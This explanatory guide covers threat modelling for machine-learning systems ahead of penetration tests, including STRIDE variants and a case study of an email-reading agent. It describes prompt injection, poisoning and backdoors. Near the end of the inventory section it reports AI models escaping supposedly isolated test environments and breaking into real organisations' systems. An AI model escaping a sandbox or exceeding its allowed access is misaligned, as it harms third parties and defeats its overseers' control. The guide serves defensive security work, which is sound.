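# Threat modelling for machine-learning systems: from a system inventory to a ranked list of risks to test

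## What threat modelling is and where it falls in a penetration test

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, from a description of a system, what could go wrong with it, who or what could cause it, and which problems deserve attention first. Software teams do it while designing a product, standards bodies do it for the specifications they write, and security testers do it before attacking a system at its owner's request. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, the consultant Adam Shostack (2024) credits many people at Microsoft with important early work on it between roughly 1999 and 2012.

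Threat modelling turns an inventory of a system's components, users, data and deployment environment into a ranked list of risks worth testing. A penetration test is one occasion for it. In a penetration test, people authorised by the system's owner spend a limited time attacking the system to find and demonstrate its weaknesses, and threat modelling comes before the attacks begin. The process is the same for a machine-learning system, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote, but the list must also include attacks that ordinary software does not face.

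### The basic terms

Suppose a company runs a spam filter on its incoming mail. The filter is a classifier, a model that labels each message as spam or legitimate. It retrains every night on messages that staff have marked as junk or moved out of the junk folder.

An *asset* is anything in or behind the system whose loss, exposure or alteration would matter. The company's money and its staff's passwords are assets behind the filter, and the filter itself and its training data are assets too. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) counts datasets, models and their parameters, access keys and source code among the assets of a machine-learning system, along with the servers and networks it runs on.

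A *threat source* is the person, group or accident that could cause harm, and testers describe it by capability, motive and access. One example is a fraudster who sends phishing mail (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also covers situations that may trigger a weakness without anyone intending it. A clerk who keeps marking suppliers' invoices as junk by mistake, until the filter starts to hide them, is therefore a threat source too.

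NIST's *Cyber Threat* entry defines a *threat* as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets or individuals through an information system. In this example, the threat is the arrival of a phishing message in the accounts department's inbox as ordinary mail.

A *vulnerability* is the weakness that makes the event possible. NIST's definition covers weaknesses in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation. Tidjon and Khomh define the word more narrowly as a software or hardware flaw, which fits the example badly because the filter has no bug. It learns from whatever staff mark, as its programmers intended, and the weakness is that nobody checks the marks. NIST's wider definition is more useful for systems that learn.

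An *attack* is the way a threat source carries out a threat. The fraudster might keep rewording and resending a message until it gets through. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft for people who write web standards, uses *harm* only for an impact on people.

A *risk*, finally, is a possible harmful event together with two ratings, its likelihood and its impact.

Changing one thing at a time shows how the terms differ. If the company stops retraining on unchecked marks, it removes a vulnerability. The fraudster still wants money, but the risk falls because there is one fewer way to succeed. If the company instead moves the same filter, still retraining on unchecked marks, to a mailbox that accepts only internal mail, the vulnerability stays but the outside fraudster loses access. If every payment needs a second person's approval, a phishing message is as likely to arrive as before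 but probably costs the company less when it does.

### Four questions

Shostack organises threat modelling around four questions. A team describes the system in answer to "What are we working on?", lists threats under "What can go wrong?", chooses a response to each under "What are we going to do about it?" and reviews its work with "Did we do a good job?" Shostack settled the wording between 2006 and 2014 and asks people not to rephrase it. Asking "What are we building?" would lead a team to analyse everything that already exists, whereas "working on" limits them to the part they can still change easily. "What can go wrong?" avoids arguments about what counts as a threat, and people with no security vocabulary can answer it. The third question has the usual risk management answers: reduce the risk, eliminate it, transfer it to somebody else, or accept it.

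The last question covers both effectiveness and efficiency. Shostack's colleagues on the *Threat Modeling Manifesto* changed it to "Did we do a good enough job?", with beginners in mind. He grants that the new wording helps a team judge its current work, but thinks it draws attention away from longer-term signs of quality, such as whether penetration tests find fewer or milder problems over the years. W3C keeps Shostack's questions and adds one after the first about who is affected. Its editors want threat models to include the people a technology could hurt, even those who never use it.

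The questions change a little in a penetration test. Shostack writes mainly for people who can still change the design, but testers usually work on a system that is already running. They answer "What are we working on?" from an inventory that somebody else may have written. Their immediate answer to "What are we going to do about it?" is to try the attack, and the owner decides later what to fix. A threat model made for testing is therefore a poor substitute for one made at design time. Testing does provide a check that designers lack, because an attack either works or it doesn't. The results can show that a listed risk was real, but they reveal little about unlisted risks unless the testers also look beyond the list.

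### The phases of a penetration test

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which practitioners wrote to describe a complete engagement, has seven phases. PTES's *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* overview gives them in this order:

1. Pre-engagement interactions, in which client and testers agree on the reasons for the test and its limits.
2. Intelligence gathering.
3. Threat modelling.
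4. Vulnerability analysis, the search for specific weaknesses.
5. Exploitation, the attempt to use them.
6. Post-exploitation, in which testers find out how much further the access they have won will take them.
7. Reporting.

Threat modelling comes after the testers have learned something about the target and before they look for specific vulnerabilities in it. PTES's *Threat Modeling* chapter breaks the phase into four steps: gather the documentation, identify primary and secondary assets, identify the threat sources, and map those sources onto the assets. In its example, the primary asset is the customer records in a customer-management application's database. The testers learn from the technical design that the same database server also holds the personnel records. These become a secondary asset, and people with no interest in the application itself may have a reason to attack it. Testers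 who looked only at the application named in the contract would have missed this.

*Risk Modeling, not "Threat Modeling"* (2011), a post on the security blog TaoSecurity, proposed calling the phase risk modelling because it deals with business assets and processes as well as attackers. The post concedes that the choice of name isn't vital. The objection is fair, since the phase produces a list of risks, but the older name has stuck.

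NIST's 2008 testing guide, Special Publication 800-115, divides a penetration test into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. None of them is called threat modelling. The closest match is in the guide's advice on planning security assessments in general, where assessors gather information about the assets, the threats of interest against them and the controls that should stop those threats. In the guide, testers also return from attack to discovery when a successful exploit gives them access to something they could not see before, which happens often. The threat model may need updating for the same reason, so a list from the first week may have to be reordered in the second.

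Testers rank risks because they have limited time. NIST notes that tests often have a narrow scope because resources, especially time, run short, while a malicious attacker can take as long as necessary. Penetration testing is also labour-intensive and can damage live systems, and NIST's guide suggests that testing an organisation's network once a year may be enough. If a list holds forty risks and each takes a day to test, a ten-day test covers only ten, and the ranking determines which thirty go untested. NIST advises testers to reproduce both the most likely and the most damaging attack patterns. A single ranking has trouble doing both, because the most likely attack is often a nuisance and the most damaging one is often rare.

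The tester's access further limits which risks they can test. In *AI cybersecurity review and testing*, the penetration tester liodeus describes working mostly as an outsider, perhaps with some credentials and a diagram from the client. Testing for corrupted training data and compromised suppliers is hard from that position, because the tester cannot see where the data or components came from. These risks may still belong near the top of the list, so somebody has to check them by other means, such as reading documents and configurations.

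### The main kinds of attack on machine-learning systems

How much an attacker knows affects all of these attacks. Tidjon and Khomh distinguish white-box attackers, who know the model's design and can access the model or its training data, from black-box attackers, who can only send queries and see the answers. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge.

*Evasion* means altering an input so that a trained model gives the wrong result, as the fraudster does by rewording a message. The attacker doesn't change the model. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for its own engineers, adds a variant in which the attacker triggers so many false alarms that the people watching the system can no longer pick out the real ones.

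*Poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker adds false examples to the training data, either to make the model wrong about particular cases or to degrade its performance overall. In one example from Marshall and colleagues, an attacker submits legitimate antivirus software as malware, so that the model learns to flag it. In 2019, before language-model assistants became widespread, they called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning.

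In *model extraction*, also called model stealing, the attacker queries a model many times and trains a substitute on the answers. The owner loses whatever value the model had as a secret. The attacker may also be able to practise evasion on the substitute without the attempts appearing in the owner's logs.

In *inference of private training data*, an attacker uses a model's answers to learn about the people in its training set. The attacker may find out that a given person's record was in the set, or reconstruct some of the record. Marshall and colleagues cite researchers who used attributes such as age, gender and hospital to predict the main procedure a patient had undergone.

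*Prompt injection* is an attack on language models, which take their instructions as text. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the owner's. The attack is indirect when the model reads this text in material it handles as part of its work, such as an email or a web page, so the attacker doesn't have to talk to the model. Liodeus counts prompt injection among the easiest attacks to try from outside because the attacker needs little more than the ability to type.

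*Misuse of connected tools* is possible when a language model can query a database, send messages or use other tools. An attacker gets the model to use these tools in ways the owner did not intend. Prompt injection is a common method, and the permissions the owner gave the tools limit the damage.

Machine-learning systems are still vulnerable to ordinary attacks. For example, someone with a stolen administrator password can replace a model. Tidjon and Khomh examined 854 machine-learning code repositories and found that the most frequent vulnerabilities were denial of service, which makes a service unavailable, and buffer overflow, a decades-old type of memory error.

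A threat also depends on what access the attacker has, which a description of the technique alone may not show. Microsoft's companion taxonomy of failures included an attack in which noise added to an X-ray image changes a normal reading to an abnormal one, and listed it as needing no special privileges. In the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), Shostack sketched the system and disagreed, because the attacker must put the altered image back into the hospital's image store, and writing to that store takes special privileges.

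### What differs from ordinary software

Changing what an ordinary program does requires changing its code or settings. A model's behaviour also depends on its training data, which people outside the company may be able to alter. Marshall and colleagues imagine a firm that trains its models on oil-futures prices collected from a well-known website. An attacker who breaks into the website can make the firm train on false prices without breaking into the firm's own systems. They conclude that the threat model should include training data and the systems that store it. Shostack agreed but wondered why they presented this as a new way of seeing trust boundaries, the lines where data passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. In his view, the boundary already existed and engineers only need to draw it.

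Language models also tend to give different outputs to the same input, because most deployments pick each next word partly at random from a set of likely ones. One failed attempt at an attack on a language model is therefore weak evidence that the attack doesn't work. A spam filter, by contrast, generally gives the same message the same verdict until it is retrained.

The most consequential difference is that a language model receives instructions and data through one channel. NIST's guide describes the older version of the problem, SQL injection, in which a web application pastes a visitor's text into a database query and the database runs part of the text as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the owner's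 instructions, the user's question and the contents of a retrieved email as one stretch of text. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to give the owner's part more weight, but this only makes the model tend to favour the owner's instructions, and an attacker can try to overcome that tendency.

### Five ways of making the list

Practitioners share most of this vocabulary but disagree about how to get from the inventory to the list. Some draw the system as a diagram and check every element against a fixed set of threat types, such as the six STRIDE categories. Others match the inventory against published catalogues of known attacks. Still others start from the harms the owner most needs to avoid and work backwards to the steps that would cause them. Many testers rely on experience, and liodeus describes mapping out the potentially vulnerable areas of an application as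 "mostly experience based". The newest proposal is to have a language model write a first draft from the system description.

These views differ on how to find the risks that matter, how to rank them, and how to turn a ranked risk into a test. PTES partly addresses these questions by requiring a model that testers can apply again in future tests with the same results, though it leaves the choice of model open. Experienced judgement does not easily meet that condition, but its defenders would reply that an attacker doesn't have to meet it either.

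## What the inventory of a machine-learning system must record

All five approaches start from the inventory, so people tend to miss threats to anything it leaves out. A tester can learn very little from the entry "uses a language model", but can already see a possible attack in "uses a language model that reads customers' email and can run commands on the developer's computer".

### The booking assistant

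*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind in detail. It presents a threat modelling method for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools. The company in its case study is invented, but the company's assistant, OpenClaw, is real open-source software, and the case study follows OpenClaw's documented capabilities and default settings.

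A solo developer runs an online booking platform for other businesses and keeps OpenClaw on a personal workstation as a helper. The developer sends it instructions through the messaging service Telegram, such as "deploy the fix to staging". It also reads customers' support email and replies on the developer's behalf. The configuration is:

- *Channels:* Telegram and email. The email connection is a plugin from OpenClaw's user community.
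- *Model:* Anthropic's Claude, which OpenClaw reaches over the internet. The API key for this (a password for programs) sits in OpenClaw's credentials folder.
- *Tools:* a shell that runs commands on the workstation, a web browser, tools for reading, writing and editing files, a tool for sending messages on any channel, and a search over long-term memory.
- *Database access:* the live PostgreSQL database behind the booking platform, which the assistant queries through the shell.
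- *Workspace:* a folder with the platform's source code, its deployment scripts and a file containing the database password and keys for outside services.
- *Sandboxing:* off, which is the default. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach.

The assistant can run commands without anyone's approval. The website, payment software and reporting dashboard all depend on the same database, the platform's only authoritative record of customers, bookings and invoices.

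Van hamme and colleagues identify seven assets: the API credentials, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, the conversation history and memory, the assistant itself, the production database, and the platform's end users. End users are on the list because the assistant can write to them in the developer's name, so an attacker who controlled the assistant could trick them into giving up their passwords.

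People who start from infrastructure can easily miss customers when they list assets. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) sorts assets into five layers (data, software, storage, system and network) and matches each layer to its usual weaknesses, such as weak authentication and improper backups for storage. The layers are a useful check on the ordinary parts of a system, but the paper defines an asset as a resource that the organisation owns, so customers don't fit in any of them.

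### Components

The entry for a model should give its name, version and producer, and any earlier model it derives from. A model file from an unknown source may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The origin also affects how much attackers know, because if a company builds on a public model, they can download that model and practise on it in private.

Van hamme and colleagues say the booking assistant's model is Claude but don't give its version. This omission matters because the provider hosts the model and can replace it, so an attack that failed in March may work in June.

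If the company trains its own model, the inventory should also cover the training pipeline. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists fifteen assets of a typical production system, drawing on Uber's and Google's machine-learning platforms. A research project usually needs far fewer, since one data scientist runs each step by hand on one computer with a fixed dataset. A production system retrains automatically on fresh data, so it also has automatic checks on incoming data, a repository of finished models, monitoring, and a feature store, which holds the processed inputs that models learn from.

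An inventory with a single entry for "the model" leaves out other parts of the system that an attacker could use. Someone who can write to the model repository can swap the model without touching the training data. Several models may use the same feature store, so one altered feature can affect all of them. Someone who controls the validation step can let a poisoned model through.

Bitton and colleagues also explain why an ordinary software inventory is not enough. The risk assessment tools they examined described a computer by its installed software, running services, file permissions and network connections, so a file of training data looked like any other file. These descriptions do not show how far the damage from altering the training data can spread beyond the computer that holds it.

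Systems built on language models have further components to record. A *retrieval store* is a collection of documents that software searches for passages to add to the model's input. Its entry should name everyone who can add a document, because each of them can attempt indirect prompt injection. The *system prompt* contains the owner's standing instructions to the model. It belongs in the inventory because developers sometimes put passwords or confidential rules in it, and a user may be able to get the model to repeat them.

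The entry for each tool should describe what it can do in practice, which may be much more than its name suggests. The booking assistant has no database tool but reaches the database through the shell. Someone who looked only for a tool with "database" in its name would conclude that the assistant could not access the bookings.

The inventory must record the name, version and source of each plugin and library. These can contain ordinary bugs, like the buffer overflows that Tidjon and Khomh found in machine-learning repositories, or malicious code from their publishers. The booking assistant's email plugin deserves particular attention because every customer message passes through it.

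### Users

A list of user accounts covers only some of the people who matter. Tidjon and Khomh offer a compact notation for the rest. It pairs each asset with each entity (a person, a group or a program) and assigns the pair an access level: none, read or write. In one of their examples, a user called john has write access to a file of training data, so he can modify or delete it. The same method applied to the booking assistant gives this table, with a column added for the text that the model reads:

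| | Production database | Workspace files | Text the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | write | write | write |
| Assistant | write | write | write |
| Customer | own bookings, through the website | none | write, by email |
| Author of a web page the assistant opens | none | none | write |

An ordinary review of permissions would omit the last column and the row for the web page's author. Yet both the customer and that author can put text in front of a model that has write access to everything else. The table lets a reviewer spot indirect prompt injection before consulting a list of attacks.

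The inventory should also record what each user gets back from the model. Bitton and colleagues distinguish eleven kinds of access an attacker might have. With score-based access, the attacker sees how confident the model is in each possible answer, and with decision-based access only the final answer. An attacker with scores can see whether a small change to an input moved the model in the direction the attacker wants, even when the answer stayed the same. Another attacker on their list needs no computer account and can only manipulate what a sensor measures, for instance by placing an object in front of a camera.

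The inventory must list data labellers, the people who tag training examples with the right answers. They are easy to forget because they may never use the finished system, but they can poison it by mistake or on purpose, and they may read sensitive records while they work. Software usually does part of the labelling or assists with it, so the inventory must also list the labelling tool as a component.

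### Data

The inventory must record how sensitive each body of data is and its provenance, meaning where it came from and who could have changed it on the way. Data with poor provenance may expose the system to poisoning or prompt injection, where an attacker puts something into the system, while the main risks for highly sensitive data are theft and leaks.

*Training data* can be at risk of both poisoning and inference. If a hospital's model learns from records that outside clinics submit, for example, an attacker might poison those records or try to infer them from the model's answers.

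*Input data* arrives while the system is running. For the booking assistant, it includes email, web pages, Telegram messages and the results of database queries. Query results can be untrustworthy even though the company owns the database, because booking records usually contain text that customers typed, such as a name or a special request. A customer could put instructions for the assistant there.

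*Memory* is what an assistant keeps from one conversation to the next. An injected instruction that gets into memory can affect later conversations, even after the source that carried it, such as an email, is gone. The inventory should therefore record what can write to memory and whether anyone reviews its contents.

*Logs* often hold copies of everything else, including customers' messages and the output of tools. The entry should also cover logs kept by outside companies. When the booking assistant reads a support email, the text goes to Anthropic's servers in the request to Claude, so customer data leaves the workstation in normal use. The inventory needs to record how long the provider keeps that text and whether it trains models on it.

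### Environment

How dangerous a piece of software is depends partly on the computer it runs on. The booking assistant runs on the developer's personal workstation with sandboxing off, so its shell commands can probably reach any file that the developer can open. An attacker who took control of the assistant would find much less on a separate machine with nothing else on it.

*Network reach* covers which outside addresses the system can contact and who can contact the system. An attacker who wants to steal records needs a way to send them out, and any permitted outgoing connection might work. The booking assistant's outgoing connections include the shell, the browser, email and Telegram.

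The inventory must record where *credentials* are stored and what they give access to. The database password is in the workspace, so anyone who can read files there can use the database without going through the assistant. The inventory should also record whether the password opens the live database or a test copy, and whether its account can change records or only read them.

The *isolation* entry should list what runs inside the sandbox and what runs outside it, though people often reduce it to yes or no. If the developer turns on OpenClaw's sandbox, for example, the shell and the file tools run inside a closed container, but the browser and the message tool still run outside it. "Sandboxed: yes" would be accurate, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the assistant can no longer send data out.

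*Monitoring* determines who would notice an attack and how soon. Van hamme and colleagues list no monitoring in the assistant's configuration. If there is none, a slow theft of customer records could continue for weeks, and a tester should record the absence in the inventory.

### From the inventory to a diagram

A data-flow diagram shows processes, data stores, outside parties and the data that moves between them. Drawing one from an inventory is largely mechanical. Running components become processes, bodies of data become stores, and people or services beyond the owner's control become outside parties. The tester then draws an arrow for each movement of data and marks the trust boundaries that the arrows cross. Most of these boundaries come from the inventory's entries for users and environment.

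In the diagram by Van hamme and colleagues, a central process called the gateway sits between the messaging channels, Claude and the tools. The arrows to email and Telegram run both ways, because the gateway receives messages and also sends them. They use the diagram to identify assets and later to find the routes an attack could take. One route starts with a customer's email:

1. The email crosses from the internet into the gateway.
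2. The gateway sends the text to Claude.
3. Claude returns a reply, which may include a shell command.
4. The shell runs the command on the workstation, and the command may query the live database.
5. The result goes back to Claude, which may include it in an email or a Telegram message.

Most people would draw a trust boundary where the email arrives. The boundary between Claude and the shell is easier to overlook, because Claude's reply comes from a known supplier and so looks trustworthy. The reply is no more trustworthy than the least trusted text that went into it. A customer wrote some of that text, and nobody can draw a boundary inside the model that keeps it separate from the rest.

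Labels on the arrows matter too. An unlabelled arrow from the shell to the database shows that the two connect, but not whether an attacker could use the account only to read data or also to cancel bookings.

### Machine-readable inventories

Software companies already produce one kind of machine-readable inventory, the *software bill of materials* (SBOM), which lists the components in a program. When researchers find a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its products contain that library. An *AI bill of materials* extends the list to models and datasets. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA called as early as 2023 for SBOMs to include AI models and their data.

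The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for these documents in May 2026. The elements fall into seven groups, covering the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. They cover models and data well. A model's entry includes its producer, version, lineage and hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if the file does. A dataset's entry includes its origin, how it was collected and labelled, and its sensitivity. The system entries also describe how data moves between components, which is a start on the diagram.

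The elements are much weaker on users and environment. Role-based access appears only as an example of a security control. No element covers who can write the text that a model reads, which credentials a tool uses, or which outside addresses the system can contact. The working group discussed an element for autonomy, meaning how far a system makes decisions on its own. Its members agreed that autonomy matters for security but left it out, partly because jurisdictions may handle it differently. This is a serious omission for the booking assistant, because a complete G7 record could list Claude, the email plugin and the database without mentioning that the assistant runs commands without anyone's approval.

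CycloneDX and SPDX are two established formats for such records. In December 2025 Ecma International, a standards body, adopted CycloneDX version 1.7 as *Standard ECMA-424*. A CycloneDX entry for a model can list the models it derives from, its training datasets, its performance and its known limitations. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* describes an invented text-to-speech model derived from a phoneme model at version 0.9.0. The example gives the training data's web address, classification ("public") and version label ("SNAPSHOT") but no hash, so a tester could not tell whether the data had changed since the training run.

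CycloneDX can describe more than models. Its *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* reserves names for properties of prompts, and the Ecma International standard provides for inventories of online services, including their addresses, the classification of their data and the direction in which it flows. Together these could describe a good part of the booking assistant's diagram. The practice is still new, though. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (2026), the official guide from the security foundation behind CycloneDX, was first published only in March 2026. CycloneDX has also announced a version 2.0 that would carry threat models and risk ratings between tools, so that the list of risks could be shared along with the inventory.

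SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, divides its format into profiles. The AI profile covers a model's architecture, training data and methods, performance and dependencies, and the Dataset profile covers sources, collection methods, quality and licensing. In January 2026, SPDX released a first candidate of version 3.1 for testing, with new profiles for services, hardware, supply chains, operations and safety (SPDX, 2026). *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the number of defined relationships between items has grown from 59 to 76. These relationships matter for threat modelling because an attack moves from one component to another, and a flat list doesn't show how the components connect.

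These formats work well for their intended purpose, which is to record what a product contains and where its parts came from. A penetration tester can import information about components and data from them, but will mostly have to interview people and look at the system to learn about its users and environment.

### When the inventory is wrong

Each entry in an inventory is a claim that somebody made at a particular time, and it can be false. Some entries become outdated. For example, a spam filter that retrains every night changes slightly each time, even though no programmer has released anything. Others are wrong from the start, often because two organisations each assume that the other has taken care of something.

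Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company's models broke into the systems of three real organisations from test environments that Anthropic and its evaluation partner wrongly believed had no internet access. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

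A false entry can do more damage than a missing one. A blank under "network reach" prompts a question, whereas a mistaken "no internet access" leads people to rule out every threat that needs a connection. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's list of elements is a useful model. It includes who wrote the record, when they last changed it and what stage the software had reached, and for several entries the author should write "unknown" when the information is unavailable. A tester can add how somebody checked each claim, if anyone did.

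Testers rarely have time to check everything, so it makes sense to start with the claims that rule threats out, such as "isolated", "read-only", "internal users only" and "a person approves each action". Many of these take little effort to check. A tester can try to reach an outside address from inside the supposedly isolated environment, or compare a model file's hash with the recorded one. If the booking platform's developer said that the assistant could only read the database, the tester could log in with the password from the workspace and list the account's permissions without reading or changing any bookings.

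## The case for checking every element of a diagram

*Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) recommends finding threats by going through the diagram one element at a time and asking fixed questions about each. The simplest method is to gather the people who know the system and write down whatever threats they think of, but the paper objects that the list then depends on what those people know and what they "happen to remember" that day. It accepts this method only for a low-risk system or a team with long experience of similar ones.

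Microsoft adopted this method after trying brainstorming. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, writes that brainstorming may work for experts, but that even they had problems with completeness and repeatability. Most of the people doing the work weren't experts, and he assumed they had received at most two hours of training in the past few years. Advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many of them, and they were reluctant to admit it. Shostack compares this advice to telling security experts to think like a professional chef.

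A fixed procedure also leaves a record. When a threat is missing from a brainstormed list, a reader can't tell whether the team ruled it out or never thought of it. If the team writes down an answer to every question about every element, the reader can see which threats they considered and why they dismissed some of them. In a penetration test, the client can then see which threats nobody tested, and next year's testers can start from the same list.

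### STRIDE-per-element

STRIDE is an acronym for six kinds of threat, each of which violates a property that a secure system should have:

| Threat | What happens | Property lost |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone pretends to be another person or program | Authentication |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Someone does something and can plausibly deny it | Non-repudiation |
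| Information disclosure | Someone sees data they should not see | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | The system stops or becomes too slow to use | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone does what they have no permission to do | Authorisation |

Not every threat applies to every part of a diagram. Someone can alter, read or block a message, for example, but the message has no permissions that an attacker could raise. Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard worked out which threats go with which element from security problems in Microsoft's own records and in CVE, the public list of known software flaws. The result is this table:

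| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | x | | x | | | |
| Process | x | x | x | x | x | x |
| Data store | | x | only for logs | x | x | |
| Data flow | | x | | x | x | |

Logs are an exception because they are almost always the defence against repudiation, according to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What Does STRIDE Have to Do with Threat Modeling* (2007). Anyone who can change a log can remove the evidence it holds.

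The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw the data-flow diagram and check that it makes sense. Every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads it, and a process must carry the data between the person and the store.
2. Look up each element's type in the table.
3. For each marked threat, ask how it could happen to this element. Write down the answer, or the reason for dismissing it.
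4. Choose a response to each threat, preferably a redesign or a standard defence.
5. Check that the diagram matches the finished system and that no question remains unanswered.

Drawing the diagram can itself expose a gap. Hernan and colleagues work through an invented system that collects sales figures from salespeople's laptops and analyses them on a server. Their first diagram had a database that nobody read, because the customer had never mentioned the readers, who could also leak the figures. They then checked each element and found threats such as a salesperson overwriting an embarrassing sale and denying it, or an attacker blocking the server on the last day of the quarter.

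### STRIDE-per-interaction

In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi (2025) recommend checking every element for small and medium systems. For large systems, they recommend a shorter variant, STRIDE-per-interaction, which covers only the data flows that cross a trust boundary.

STRIDE-per-interaction, the shorter variant, depends more on correct boundaries. Suppose a tester diagrams the booking assistant and overlooks the boundary between Claude and the shell. The tester would then skip the flow that carries Claude's commands under STRIDE-per-interaction, but would still check it for tampering under STRIDE-per-element.

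Hernan and colleagues considered a similar case, a flow between the analysis program and its database inside one trust boundary. They would spend less effort on it than on the flow from the laptops, but they would still check it, because the program and database might run on different machines. Jaal and Bahsi follow the per-element method only in part, since they leave out any element that interacts with nothing outside its own trust boundary.

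### Placing a model in the diagram

The type an analyst gives an element determines which questions they ask about it, and it isn't obvious what type a model is. Jaal and Bahsi found no agreement on this in earlier case studies. One study drew the model as an outside party, so the table listed only spoofing and repudiation, and nothing prompted the analyst to ask whether an attacker could alter or steal the model.

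Their own example is a healthcare system that collects readings from patients' sensors and uses a model, developed by the hospital, to support medical decisions. They drew data engineering, training, tuning and performance monitoring as processes, and the model registry as a data store. The registry holds the finished models and their version records, and it waits for queries and answers them much like a database. They put a boundary between data engineering and training because different teams may handle the labelled data and an attacker would want to poison it.

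Asking the usual questions then revealed attacks on machine learning. Tampering with the flow that carries a patient's data to the model means evasion. Information disclosure there means reading the patient's data, which an attacker can also use to build a substitute model. Tampering with the registry means swapping in a malicious model.

The machine-learning part of the diagram has fourteen elements, and the table gives 54 questions for them. Jaal and Bahsi ended up with 18 threats, eight specific to machine learning and ten conventional. Four experts from their professional networks reviewed the results and agreed that the threats were relevant. Three of them also named threats that deserved more attention or were missing, including privilege escalation, rogue employees and backdoors. Jaal and Bahsi replied that these aren't specific to machine learning, though they conceded that some deserve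 another look. The table has a question about elevation of privilege for every process, so a thorough pass should have covered it. The procedure makes omissions visible, but people can still answer its questions too quickly.

### Changing the questions

In their 2019 guidance for Microsoft, Marshall and colleagues kept the diagram, brought training data into the threat model, and added questions to ask in a review. How would you know if someone had poisoned your data? Do you train on data that users supply? Can you go back to an earlier version of the model? Does the model return raw confidence scores that someone could record and copy?

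The guidance also matches each attack to a familiar kind of security problem and, in most cases, a severity:

| Attack | Familiar parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Altering an input to get a chosen wrong answer | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Altering an input to get any wrong answer | Temporary denial of service | Important |
| Poisoning data so that the model gets particular cases wrong | A host with a hidden malicious program | Critical |
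| Poisoning data to degrade the whole model | Denial of service by a logged-in user | Important |
| Reconstructing private training data | Covert information disclosure | Important, or critical for personal data |

These parallels help security engineers who know little about machine learning, but some are loose. Marshall and colleagues call the first attack elevation of privilege because the attacker "is now in control of your model". However, a fraudster who gets one message past a spam filter has controlled only how the filter classified that message.

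*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) changes the STRIDE procedure. In its method, STRIDE-AI, the analyst lists the assets at each stage from data collection to maintenance, asks how each could fail, decides which security properties each one needs, and matches each property to its STRIDE threat. The paper also redefines the properties for machine learning. For instance, a training set is confidential if observing the model reveals no more about any one entry than observing a model trained with a random entry in its place. This definition makes precise what it means to protect private training data against inference.

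One case study applied the method to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. The labelled training data needs authenticity and integrity, so the threats are spoofing and tampering. An attacker could tamper with the data by injecting false sensor readings, but the case study rules this out because the devices at the plants sign their data. An attacker could also change the labels, which the signatures don't protect because the company adds them after the readings arrive. An analyst who noted only that the data was signed would have missed this second threat.

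STRIDE-AI produces a shorter list than the full table, but leaves more to the analyst's judgement. None of the eight data assets in the solar example has confidentiality among its properties, so the list includes no information disclosure threats to them. That may be right for readings from a solar farm, but the analyst has to decide it before looking for threats. Jaal and Bahsi also criticise STRIDE-AI for leaving the link between the threats and the diagram unclear, and for borrowing a failure analysis from safety engineering that security staff find complex.

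*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false or hostile material in what the agent remembers or reads), unsafe use of tools, and subversion of the agent's reasoning. The paper's platform automates the analysis with language models, but an analyst can use the category without it. The added letter is a useful reminder, but it overlaps with the original six categories because it describes how an attack happens, while they describe what goes wrong. An injected instruction that makes an agent leak customer records is both "A" and information disclosure, so a team that counts threats by category may count it twice.

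Microsoft's 2026 guidance moves further from the original method. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting with assets, including users' trust and the correctness of answers, and deciding early which actions the system must never take. Teams then map how the system actually works, including which outside data comes in, which tools the model can use, and where a person must approve an action. The guidance treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary because trusted instructions mix with untrusted text there. A companion page, *Complete AI threat modeling*, has teams document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions. Neither page goes through the six STRIDE categories, but a team that follows both will produce most of what a STRIDE analysis needs.

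### Husky AI

Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* follows the method from diagram to planned attacks. The blogger built Husky AI, a website that detects whether an uploaded picture shows a husky. Microsoft's free threat modelling tool generated 96 threats from the diagram. The blogger found many of them repetitive, but liked that the tool raised issues that people forget.

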